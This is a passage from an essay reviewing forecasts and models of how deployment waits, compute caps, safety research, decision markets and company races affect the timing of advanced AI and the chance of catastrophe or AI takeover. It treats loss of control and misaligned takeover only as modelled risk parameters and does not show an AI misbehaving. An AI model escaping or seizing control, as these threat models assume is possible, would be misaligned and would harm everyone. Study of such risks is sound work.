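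*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) instead adds up the waits, assuming that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the loss of control. If nothing happened during each 14-day wait, the waits would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström meant this as a generous estimate, and it is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days. He still considered it pitifully short, and objected that Anthropic would not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors did too.

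The pretraining delay has so little effect because it holds up only one training run. Researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use them. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this accumulation of methods an algorithmic overhang and gives it as a reason to restrict the use of new models instead of their training.

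Cutting computing power also slows research less than in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a company halves the computing power it uses for research and keeps its labour the same, progress falls to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its former speed. Researchers have fewer experiments to learn from, but they can choose the most promising ones.

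The formula matters for choosing between a waiting period and a cap on computing power. A waiting period slows research by taking away the newest AI labour, so its effect depends on how much of current progress is due to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half, while METR guesses about 80 percent. If he is right, the estimates for waiting periods are probably too high, and a cap is the better tool.

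The two measures also take effect at different times. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a lag to do more later. They would ideally combine the two.

Legal details can shrink the delay further. Lifland generously assumed that the 60 to 90 day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many small upgrades that each fall outside the rule. annawang's version addresses this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. But it lets a company register an unfinished version with an auditor and keep training during the wait, so part of the wait would cause no delay.

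All these delays are small next to the uncertainty about the baseline. ronbodkin changed one assumption about research judgement, which moved the forecast date of TED-AI by twenty months. Such a change affects the forecasts both with and without the policy, so forecasters may know the length of the delay better than they know either date. They still do not know it well, and Lifland described his figures as medians of wide distributions.

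### From extra months to less danger

For people who fear a catastrophe, a later date is useful mainly if something makes AI safer in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the link between delay and safety for the period from the Automated Coder (AI that fully automates software engineering) to TED-AI. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and total computing power doubles every six months.

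Capabilities research raises a capability level, F, from 0 to 1, and speeds up as the models improve. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Knowledge reduces both in the same proportion, so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model.

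At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, or a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Suppose the company stops improving its models for the first 12 months but continues safety research at the usual rate. Each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After a year, the remaining hazard is 0.356 times the original, or 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018 because the existing model is a little dangerous. The total is about 0.511, or a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

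The 75 and 40 percent risk figures are inputs, so they don't show that a one-year pause would reduce the risk by that much. Both come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote that they were highly uncertain and gave the numbers "for the sake of example". Their 40 percent figure was for a system of outside risk assessments, not a pause. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to bring the risk down to 40 percent. The result was 8.3 percent a month, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

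Other forecasters start from much lower risks. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Someone who accepts the inputs can use the model to work out what follows from such judgements, including which promises a regulator could keep.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

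Regulators might want to promise that the danger will never exceed a certain level and that safety rules will not let a rival country overtake. Gan represents the first promise as a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the total hazard from three companies, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Gan represents the second as a deadline, which requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

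Whether a regulator can keep both depends on how productive safety research is. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so the hazard would have to be halved about 5.8 times. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction at least 17.2 months. Safety research has diminishing returns, so using twenty times the usual share of computing power makes it only 2.74 times as fast.

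The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumed, no policy can keep both promises, even with a different schedule, because 30 months would be too little time to learn what the final model requires.

Gan then looks for a policy that does work, and proposes "learn-then-replay":

1. For 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and does not improve its models.
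2. It then repeats the original 18 months of development, exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the research that once took half of it now takes an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, and customers still get nothing.

This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumed. No policy can keep both if research is less than 57 percent as productive. At exactly 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8 percent.

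Under the policy, customers lose all of the value of AI services for the first 30 months, but only 13 percent over five years. In the model, computing power grows about a thousandfold over those five years and the services also improve, so most of the value comes near the end.

The weakest assumption here is that computing power keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does. It would grow 32-fold over the 30 months, and because the company would have no customers, investors or a government would have to pay for that growth. If they did not, an eighth of the company's computing power would not be enough to repeat its old research, and the second stage would be slower, less safe or both.

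With better evidence about safety research, customers would lose much less under the policy. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as Gan assumed, the company could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. In this model, ruling out productivities between 69 and 100 percent is therefore worth almost 9 percent of five years of AI services. This gain requires no new evidence about when AI will arrive at full speed.

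### Which months are worth most

The AI Futures Project prefers to gain time late in the takeoff, when more capable AIs can help with safety research and going too fast is most dangerous. On Gan's main assumptions, earlier pauses help more. A month's pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117. Later pauses reduce it less, and after month 15.9 a pause adds to the danger, because the company is then waiting with a very dangerous model and has little development left to make safer.

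The disagreement depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether early lessons still apply to later models. Gan compared four cases of a 12-month pause that moves all capabilities research into safety. In each case, the chance of catastrophe without the pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best time |
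|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then it adds about three percentage points. The result depends much more on whether early knowledge lasts than on when the pause begins. The AI Futures Project may still be right about real AI, since nobody knows how much today's safety methods will help with far more capable systems. But on Gan's main assumptions, a month gained early by capping computing power would be worth more than a month gained late by a waiting period. The number of months a policy gains is therefore a poor measure of its benefit.

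Risk can even fall without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power for safety research from customers rather than from capabilities research. If most of the extra safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts with a lower estimate, while the arrival dates stay the same. For the same loss to customers, the rules Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. These results rest on the same kind of guesses about how productive safety research is, but they show why an official should not judge a safety policy only by how long it postpones AI.

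### What competing companies would choose

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to three companies that compete to arrive first. A company's reasons for slowing down differ from a regulator's because the company bears the whole commercial loss, while its rivals also benefit from the reduced danger. In the example, the racing companies take 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 4.1 percent.

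If the companies stopped competing for the commercial prize but each still ignored the danger it caused the others, the gap in risk would shrink by more than 90 percent, assuming a full-speed risk of 75 percent. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, it would shrink by 69 percent. Gan warns that these shares depend on whether one first removes the competition or the disregard for the danger to others. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap when the full-speed risk is 75 percent and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

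The 18 months are again an input, since Gan set the strength of competition so that companies would choose that speed. The 69 months follow from the model but would require an extreme rule. Halving the share of computing power for capabilities research, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens the period only from 18 to 22.1 months, because computing power keeps growing. By the same formula, lengthening it to 69 months would require cutting the share to about 0.06 percent.

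Gan also finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. This is a reason to expect less from Anthropic's 14-day wait than from a law that applied the same wait to everyone.

### Scoring a forecast for a policy nobody adopted

Forecasters usually learn how good they are by comparing their probabilities with what happens. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 60 percent to an event that happened scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16.

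In the earlier example, a forecaster gives SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If no slowdown happens and SAR arrives by then, the first forecast scores 0.16. The second gets no score, whatever probability the forecaster gave. The estimated effect of the slowdown is the difference between the two forecasts, so an official who relies on that estimate is relying on a forecast that nobody can check.

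Once a company adopts a policy, as Anthropic has with its 14-day wait, no one can test the forecast of what would have happened without it. We could also learn almost nothing about a two-week delay from a single arrival date when the baseline forecast is uncertain by many months. If SAR arrived in October 2027, Lifland's estimate of the delay and one four times as large would both remain plausible.

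The AI Futures Project argues that regulators cannot assess existential risk by waiting to see which companies cause a disaster, because a single failure would be permanent. Forecasters also cannot build up a record of such disasters to learn from.

Forecasters can still test parts of their forecasting models. The effect of a waiting period depends on how much slower research is with older AI, and a company can measure that by giving some teams the new AI model and others the old one. If research slowed by 5 percent when forecasters had predicted 20, they would have to lower their estimate of the delay. Anthropic could also randomly vary how long it waits with each AI model, though it might not release enough of them to get a clear answer before SAR arrives.

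A good record on other questions is some evidence too. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial slowdown. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's two voluntary measures would move that date by only a couple of weeks, so people can still score the forecast with little argument about whether a substantial slowdown occurred. If the forecast proves accurate, the model behind it will deserve more trust, but the model could be right about the baseline and still be wrong about the effect of a 15 percent cap, which no company has ever tried.

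### Decision markets

Betting markets are another way to get a forecast for each policy. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government that separates forecasts from values. Elected representatives would define what counts as a good outcome, and markets would then estimate which policies would bring it about.

A decision market on a pause in AI development would have two contracts, each paying $1 if SAR arrives by the end of 2028. The organisers cancel and refund all trades in the first contract if the government doesn't pause development, and all trades in the second if it does. If the first trades at 35 cents and the second at 60, a pause seems to lower the chance of SAR by 25 percentage points.

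But a trader in the first contract gains or loses money only if the government pauses. The price is therefore an ordinary conditional probability, not a causal one, and can mislead officials in the same way. If governments mostly pause when AI is advancing fast, the contract for a pause could trade above the one for carrying on, even when a pause would delay SAR and every trader is well informed and honest.

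The distortion comes from information that the government gets after trading ends, or that traders never see. If officials published everything they knew and decided as soon as the market closed, the prices would already reflect the reasons for the decision. This is difficult in AI policy because much of the evidence is secret. For example, METR's most informative findings about Anthropic are redacted in the public report, but a government might read them before deciding.

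Choosing the policy at random can also break the link between the danger and the decision. The organisers could cancel all trades except in a small share of cases, say 1 percent, in which a lottery chooses the policy. The lottery's choice doesn't depend on the speed of AI progress, so the prices would reflect the effect of the policy. In *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed that traders in such markets have reason to bet honestly if every option has some chance of being chosen and the payments are larger for the less likely options.

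A city could use such a lottery to choose among routine policies, but few governments would let one decide whether to halt AI development, even with odds of one in a hundred. If traders expect officials to overrule the lottery when the danger looks serious, the selection effect returns. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, so the contracts would have to cover something people can observe and survive, such as the best model's score a year later or the number of serious incidents. Someone would still have to judge how those measures relate to the danger.

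## When forecasts and rivals' reactions change the date

A government that reads a forecast of dangerous AI may act on it and so change the outcome. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered what it predicted, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

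A forecast can make the event it predicts less likely or more likely. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up, so the forecast turns out wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, give the opposite example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts about AI could have both effects. A warning of catastrophe may lead governments to take precautions that prevent it. A prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028 may persuade investors to pay for more computing power and rivals to hurry, which would bring the date closer.

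### The year 2000 bug

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, it is hard to tell whether the warning worked or the danger was never serious. The best-known case is the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s often stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* warned that the United States had no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running. Organisations around the world spent something like $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, according to ERP Today's *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*

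January 1, 2000 passed with only minor problems. The committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted". Sceptics also claimed to have been right. In *Y2K*, the economist John Quiggin recalls arguing beforehand that only critical systems needed special attention, and that it was better to fix faults in most others as they appeared.

The quiet New Year barely helped decide between these views, because both sides had expected repaired systems to run smoothly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought the bug was equally likely to be serious or minor. Repaired systems would have a 95 percent chance of running smoothly if it was serious and a 99 percent chance if it was minor. A smooth night would lower the chance that the bug was serious only from 50 to 49 percent.

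Places that did little to prepare are more informative. Governments advised people not to travel to Italy or Russia, and many expected small businesses to fail, but neither those countries nor small businesses had much trouble. If unprepared places had a 20 percent chance of avoiding much trouble with a serious bug and a 95 percent chance with a minor one, the fact that they avoided it lowers the probability that the bug was serious to 17 percent.

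Defenders of the repairs have two replies. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) points out that less prepared countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping with failures. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies distributed their repairs worldwide, so people who did nothing still benefited. If these facts raise the 20 percent to 60, the chance that the bug was serious becomes 39 percent, and the question is unsettled again.

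Timing is harder for the defenders to explain. Many programs began handling 2000 dates before that year arrived, and the consultancy Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would come early. Quiggin and other sceptics noticed that 1999 was passing without serious incidents, and predicted that even unprepared countries would be fine. They made that prediction before anyone knew the result, so it deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards.

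Engineers could have settled much of the argument by keeping unrepaired copies of important systems, setting their clocks forward and recording what broke, how much harm it would have done and how long a repair would have taken. ERP Today mentions a story that the US Navy set its computers' clocks forward and everything carried on as normal, but this shows little unless the computers were unrepaired. Researchers could also have compared similar companies that used the same software and differed only in how much they had spent on repairs. Quiggin complains that hardly anyone did serious research of this kind.

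The answer probably differs between systems, so Quiggin and a software engineer who replied to him could both be right about their own workplaces. The engineer had found faults that would have affected a company testing medical samples for millions of patients. Quiggin's organisation mostly produced reports and received advice to check its microwave ovens.

AI companies can still collect this kind of evidence. OpenAI's tests of models without their usual safeguards are similar to running an unrepaired copy, since they show what the safeguards prevent. If AI causes no disaster in the next few years, records of such tests will help people judge whether the precautions prevented one.

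### A public forecast that still comes true

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that forecasters may be able to publish accurate predictions even when people's reactions change the outcome, a possibility that Morgenstern's argument seems to put in doubt. Herbert Simon published a similar result about election forecasts in the same year.

Let R(p) be the chance of an event after someone publishes the forecast p. A correct public forecast is a value for which p = R(p), which mathematicians call a fixed point. Suppose that an AI disaster has a 60 percent chance without any warning, and that precautions lower the chance by half a point for every point in the published forecast. The forecaster should publish 40 percent, because

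60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40

Publishing the original 60 percent would lower the chance to 30 percent, so a forecaster who ignored the reaction would be wrong.

Such a value always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it has to touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal.

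The weak point is the assumption that reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think social reactions are rarely so smooth. Trigger rules, for example, are meant to cause a jump. Suppose governments will pause AI development if the published risk is at least 50 percent, and the risk is 70 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one. Any published forecast below 50 percent is then too low, and any forecast of 50 percent or more is too high.

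Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets around this by letting forecasters choose their forecasts partly at random. In the example, they could publish 49 percent about two thirds of the time and 50 percent otherwise. The average forecast and the average outcome would then both be about 49 percent, although the actual risk would be either 70 or 10 percent each time. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently without knowing in advance how people react. However, the algorithm has to learn from many rounds of forecasts and outcomes. A bank has that data for its loans, but no such data exists for the arrival of superintelligence.

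Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in a well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result does not show how to discover R. An AI forecaster who wanted to publish the 40 percent figure would need to know how strongly governments react to warnings, which may be harder to predict than the technology.

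### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if published. Suppose that AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if investors spend little and a 60 percent chance if they spend a lot. They spend little if the published forecast is 30 percent or less, and a lot if it is 50 percent or more. Between those two forecasts, spending and the resulting chance of AGI rise linearly with the forecast. Forecasts of 20, 40 and 60 percent would then all be correct. The 40 percent forecast is unstable, because a slightly higher forecast would raise spending enough to push the actual chance above that forecast too.

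*Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which the chance of an event likewise depends on average opinion. Opinion appears to settle at one of the self-consistent values, but occasionally it suddenly reverses. If AI investment works like this, a long period of stable forecasts would not show that the forecast date was the only possible one.

A forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between 20 and 60 percent, since both are accurate. The 20 percent forecast leads to a better result if early arrival is dangerous, while the 60 percent forecast does if early arrival would bring cures sooner at little risk.

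Perdomo and colleagues study this kind of feedback in machine learning, where a company may use a model's predictions to make decisions about millions of people. They call a model performatively stable if it predicts the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model would. A performatively optimal model, which may be a different one, has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces.

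One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent, a forecast of 75 percent is exactly right and has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. A forecast of 83 percent raises the chance of heads only to 77 percent, but it scores slightly better, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score more than the error worsens it. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy scores would therefore have a reason to push people towards the predicted outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

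Neither standard depends on whether the outcome is good. In the warning example, publishing 90 percent instead of 40 would cut the chance of disaster to 15 percent. But the forecast would be false, and people would take more precautions than they would have chosen had they known the truth. After a few such warnings, they would probably stop reacting.

### Have AI forecasts changed what people do?

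The best-documented influence of an AI forecast is on its readers' attention. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027* and that the scenario drew considerable attention from AI researchers and the media. This doesn't show that the forecast led to action. More than a year after *AI 2027* came out, Axios described the Trump administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. The scenario may have contributed to that change, but AI also became much more capable in that time, and officials could see this for themselves.

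Aschenbrenner has used early dates to argue for racing, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors have used them to argue for slowing down. These opposite uses make it hard to guess even the direction of the overall effect.

The claim that short timelines have attracted investment is plausible but still conjecture. Better AI would lead forecasters to expect AGI sooner and investors to spend more, so shorter timelines and higher investment would appear together even if no investor had read a forecast. Stronger evidence would be internal documents showing that a company changed its budget because of a forecast, or a jump in spending just after a forecast that contained no news about the technology.

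There is better evidence that companies react to one another. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, notes that Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products to compete. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that holding back "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept going. Both companies were responding to what competitors had done or were expected to do, and neither episode shows that a published timeline influenced them.

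### Why one company's calculation goes wrong

Under the earlier rule for a month's delay, the danger depended on one decision maker. Suppose a company's new system has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if released now and 6 percent if released in a year. Without rivals, the company should probably wait. But if a rival will release an equally risky system in two months, the danger stays at about 10 percent if the company waits, and the company loses the market to the rival. The company therefore needs a forecast of the danger for each combination of its own choice and its rival's, and the rival's choice depends on what it expects the company to do.

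Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, carries this to an extreme. Two countries or companies are racing to deploy AGI. V is the value of success, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the harm that each side suffers if it is not, and I what the leader spends on deployment. The follower gets a share S of the benefits. The two payoffs are

leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

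follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The disaster term is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Suppose V is 50, π is 80 percent, D is 200, I is 10 and the winner takes everything. Leading is worth 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and following is worth −40. Each side would rather lead, even though leading has a negative expected payoff. If D doubles, the payoffs fall to −50 and −80, and leading is still better by 30.

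With these numbers, a player prefers leading to following once V is above 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only above 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". A planner who counted the harm to both sides would wait until V reached 112.5. A worse disaster widens the suicide region because it raises the two higher thresholds but not the lowest.

The race gets worse when players trust themselves more than their rivals. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance, the value of leading rises by 0.1 × 200 = 20. The people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to hurry, and both sides may think this way about each other. By the same formula, a player who believed its rival was more careful would have a reason to let it go first.

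These results assume that a player who waits ends up as the follower because the rival goes ahead. If both sides wait, nobody deploys anything and each gets zero, which is better than −10. D does not cancel in that comparison. If both used the time to raise π to 95 percent, leading would then be worth 27.5.

Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to RAND's players choosing before the race begins, while his are already in it. But it matters more whether each side can believe that the other will wait, and this can still be possible at times after a race has started.

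This also weakens Tan's claim that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would not slow the race. A warning shot would not change the choice between leading and following, but it could make both sides value mutual restraint more, and so make an agreement to check each other's work more attractive.

Tan proposes three ways to change the incentives:

- **Liability.** The leader deposits money before deploying and loses it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan's formula sets the chance of losing the deposit equal to the chance that the AGI is unsafe. A deposit of twice D, or 400 in the example, would then make the leader wait as long as the planner. Nobody could deposit twice the value of the world, so this works mainly for disasters that people survive, although a smaller deposit would still delay deployment somewhat.
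- **Sharing the prize.** In the example, the leader would wait as long as the planner if the follower received about 44 percent of the benefits. With an equal split, nobody would gain anything by going first.
- **Verification.** If inspectors can show that a rival is years behind, the leader can afford to be careful. But if they show that it is about to succeed, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants inspections combined with sharing.

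A published forecast can have the same effects as an inspection. Credible evidence that nobody will have AGI before 2035 would give everyone less reason to rush, while evidence that a rival is six months away could lead others to speed up.

### A race to release

In Qi's model, two companies also rush their releases, even though the model has no extinction and does not assume that the winner takes everything. The companies improve their systems with diminishing returns, and better systems do less harm. The first company to release gets 70 percent of the market. Both companies discount future profits and bear none of the harm to society.

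If one unit of time is a year, release happens after 0.38 years, when quality is about 32 percent of its maximum. The best release time for society is after 2.64 years, when quality is 93 percent.

| Policy | Release time | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Voluntary commitments that companies keep | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

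A company with no competitors would release after 2.40 years, so most of the gap comes from the race and only a little from ignoring the harm. The result depends mainly on the prize for being first. Under Qi's formula, if the first company got 60 percent of the market instead of 70, the release would move from 0.38 years to about 0.72. Adding more companies makes the release earlier, so safety conflicts with the usual aim of promoting competition.

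Voluntary promises work in the model if each company can see whether the other keeps its word and can punish it for cheating. Otherwise both companies ignore their promises. A minimum standard does not require the companies to police each other, but regulators have to be able to measure quality and enforce the standard everywhere the companies could release.

Some of Qi's results are less secure than they look. Qi reports that both companies release at 0.38, but under the model's payoffs, a company whose rival has just released would earn more by waiting until 2.40 than by releasing at the same time. If one company released early and the other late, welfare would be slightly above zero instead of −0.587.

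Qi's most surprising claim, that a compulsory waiting period makes AI worse, doesn't follow from Qi's own formulas. Qi argues that because companies must stop improving a system once they submit it, they would submit it earlier to keep their place in the queue. But the wait postpones the leader's and the follower's profits equally, so it cancels out when companies compare leading with following, as Tan's disaster does. By Qi's formulas, the companies should still submit at 0.38, and users would get the same system later. A real waiting period could still backfire if companies won customers by announcing first. Qi accepts that a wait improves quality if companies may keep working on the system during it, which is a good reason for the rule to allow it.

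### What forecasters can do

Forecasters can avoid many of these problems by publishing a forecast for each policy. In the example of governments that pause at 50 percent, no single figure was correct, but a forecast of 70 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one is correct whatever governments do next. A trigger rule should therefore use the risk without a pause, which stays at 70 percent after the pause begins. If it uses the overall risk, that figure will drop to 10 percent once the pause begins, and the pause will seem unjustified.

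Each forecast still has to include other people's reactions. "If Anthropic pauses" could mean that its rivals pause too, carry on as before or speed up to take its customers, and each would lead to a different date. Forecasters should say which they assume and how much investment they expect. Lifland and colleagues partly did this by assuming no substantial slowdown. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. A forecaster who expects to be ignored can reasonably publish dates that leave out the reaction, but should revise them if governments start to listen.

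It also seems sensible to separate forecasters from people who gain from the forecast. Programmers earned money from fear of the year 2000 bug, and a company raising money to build AGI benefits if investors think it is close. Campaigners have an interest in urgency too, and the AI Futures Project both forecasts early arrival and proposes a delay until 2040. However, those with an interest often know the most. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had predicted recent progress better than nearly everyone else, so ignoring them would have made forecasts worse. Publishing the data and the model, and having outsiders repeat the calculation, is a better safeguard than excluding insiders. Anthropic's redactions show that companies are far from allowing this.

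Withholding early AGI forecasts for fear of a race would mainly keep them from legislators, workers and safety researchers, who would lose time to prepare, and outsiders could not check them for mistakes. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which do not affect events. But a private forecast does affect events if anyone acts on it, and an AI company that expects AGI in 2027 will plan for 2027 whether or not it publishes the date. Rivals would still guess, and in Tan's account uncertainty about a rival's progress is itself a reason to rush.

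The case for withholding details is stronger when they would help someone cause harm. When Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses, they announced the danger but not the methods. An AI forecaster could likewise publish the probability that a dangerous capability will arrive by 2028 without explaining how to build it.
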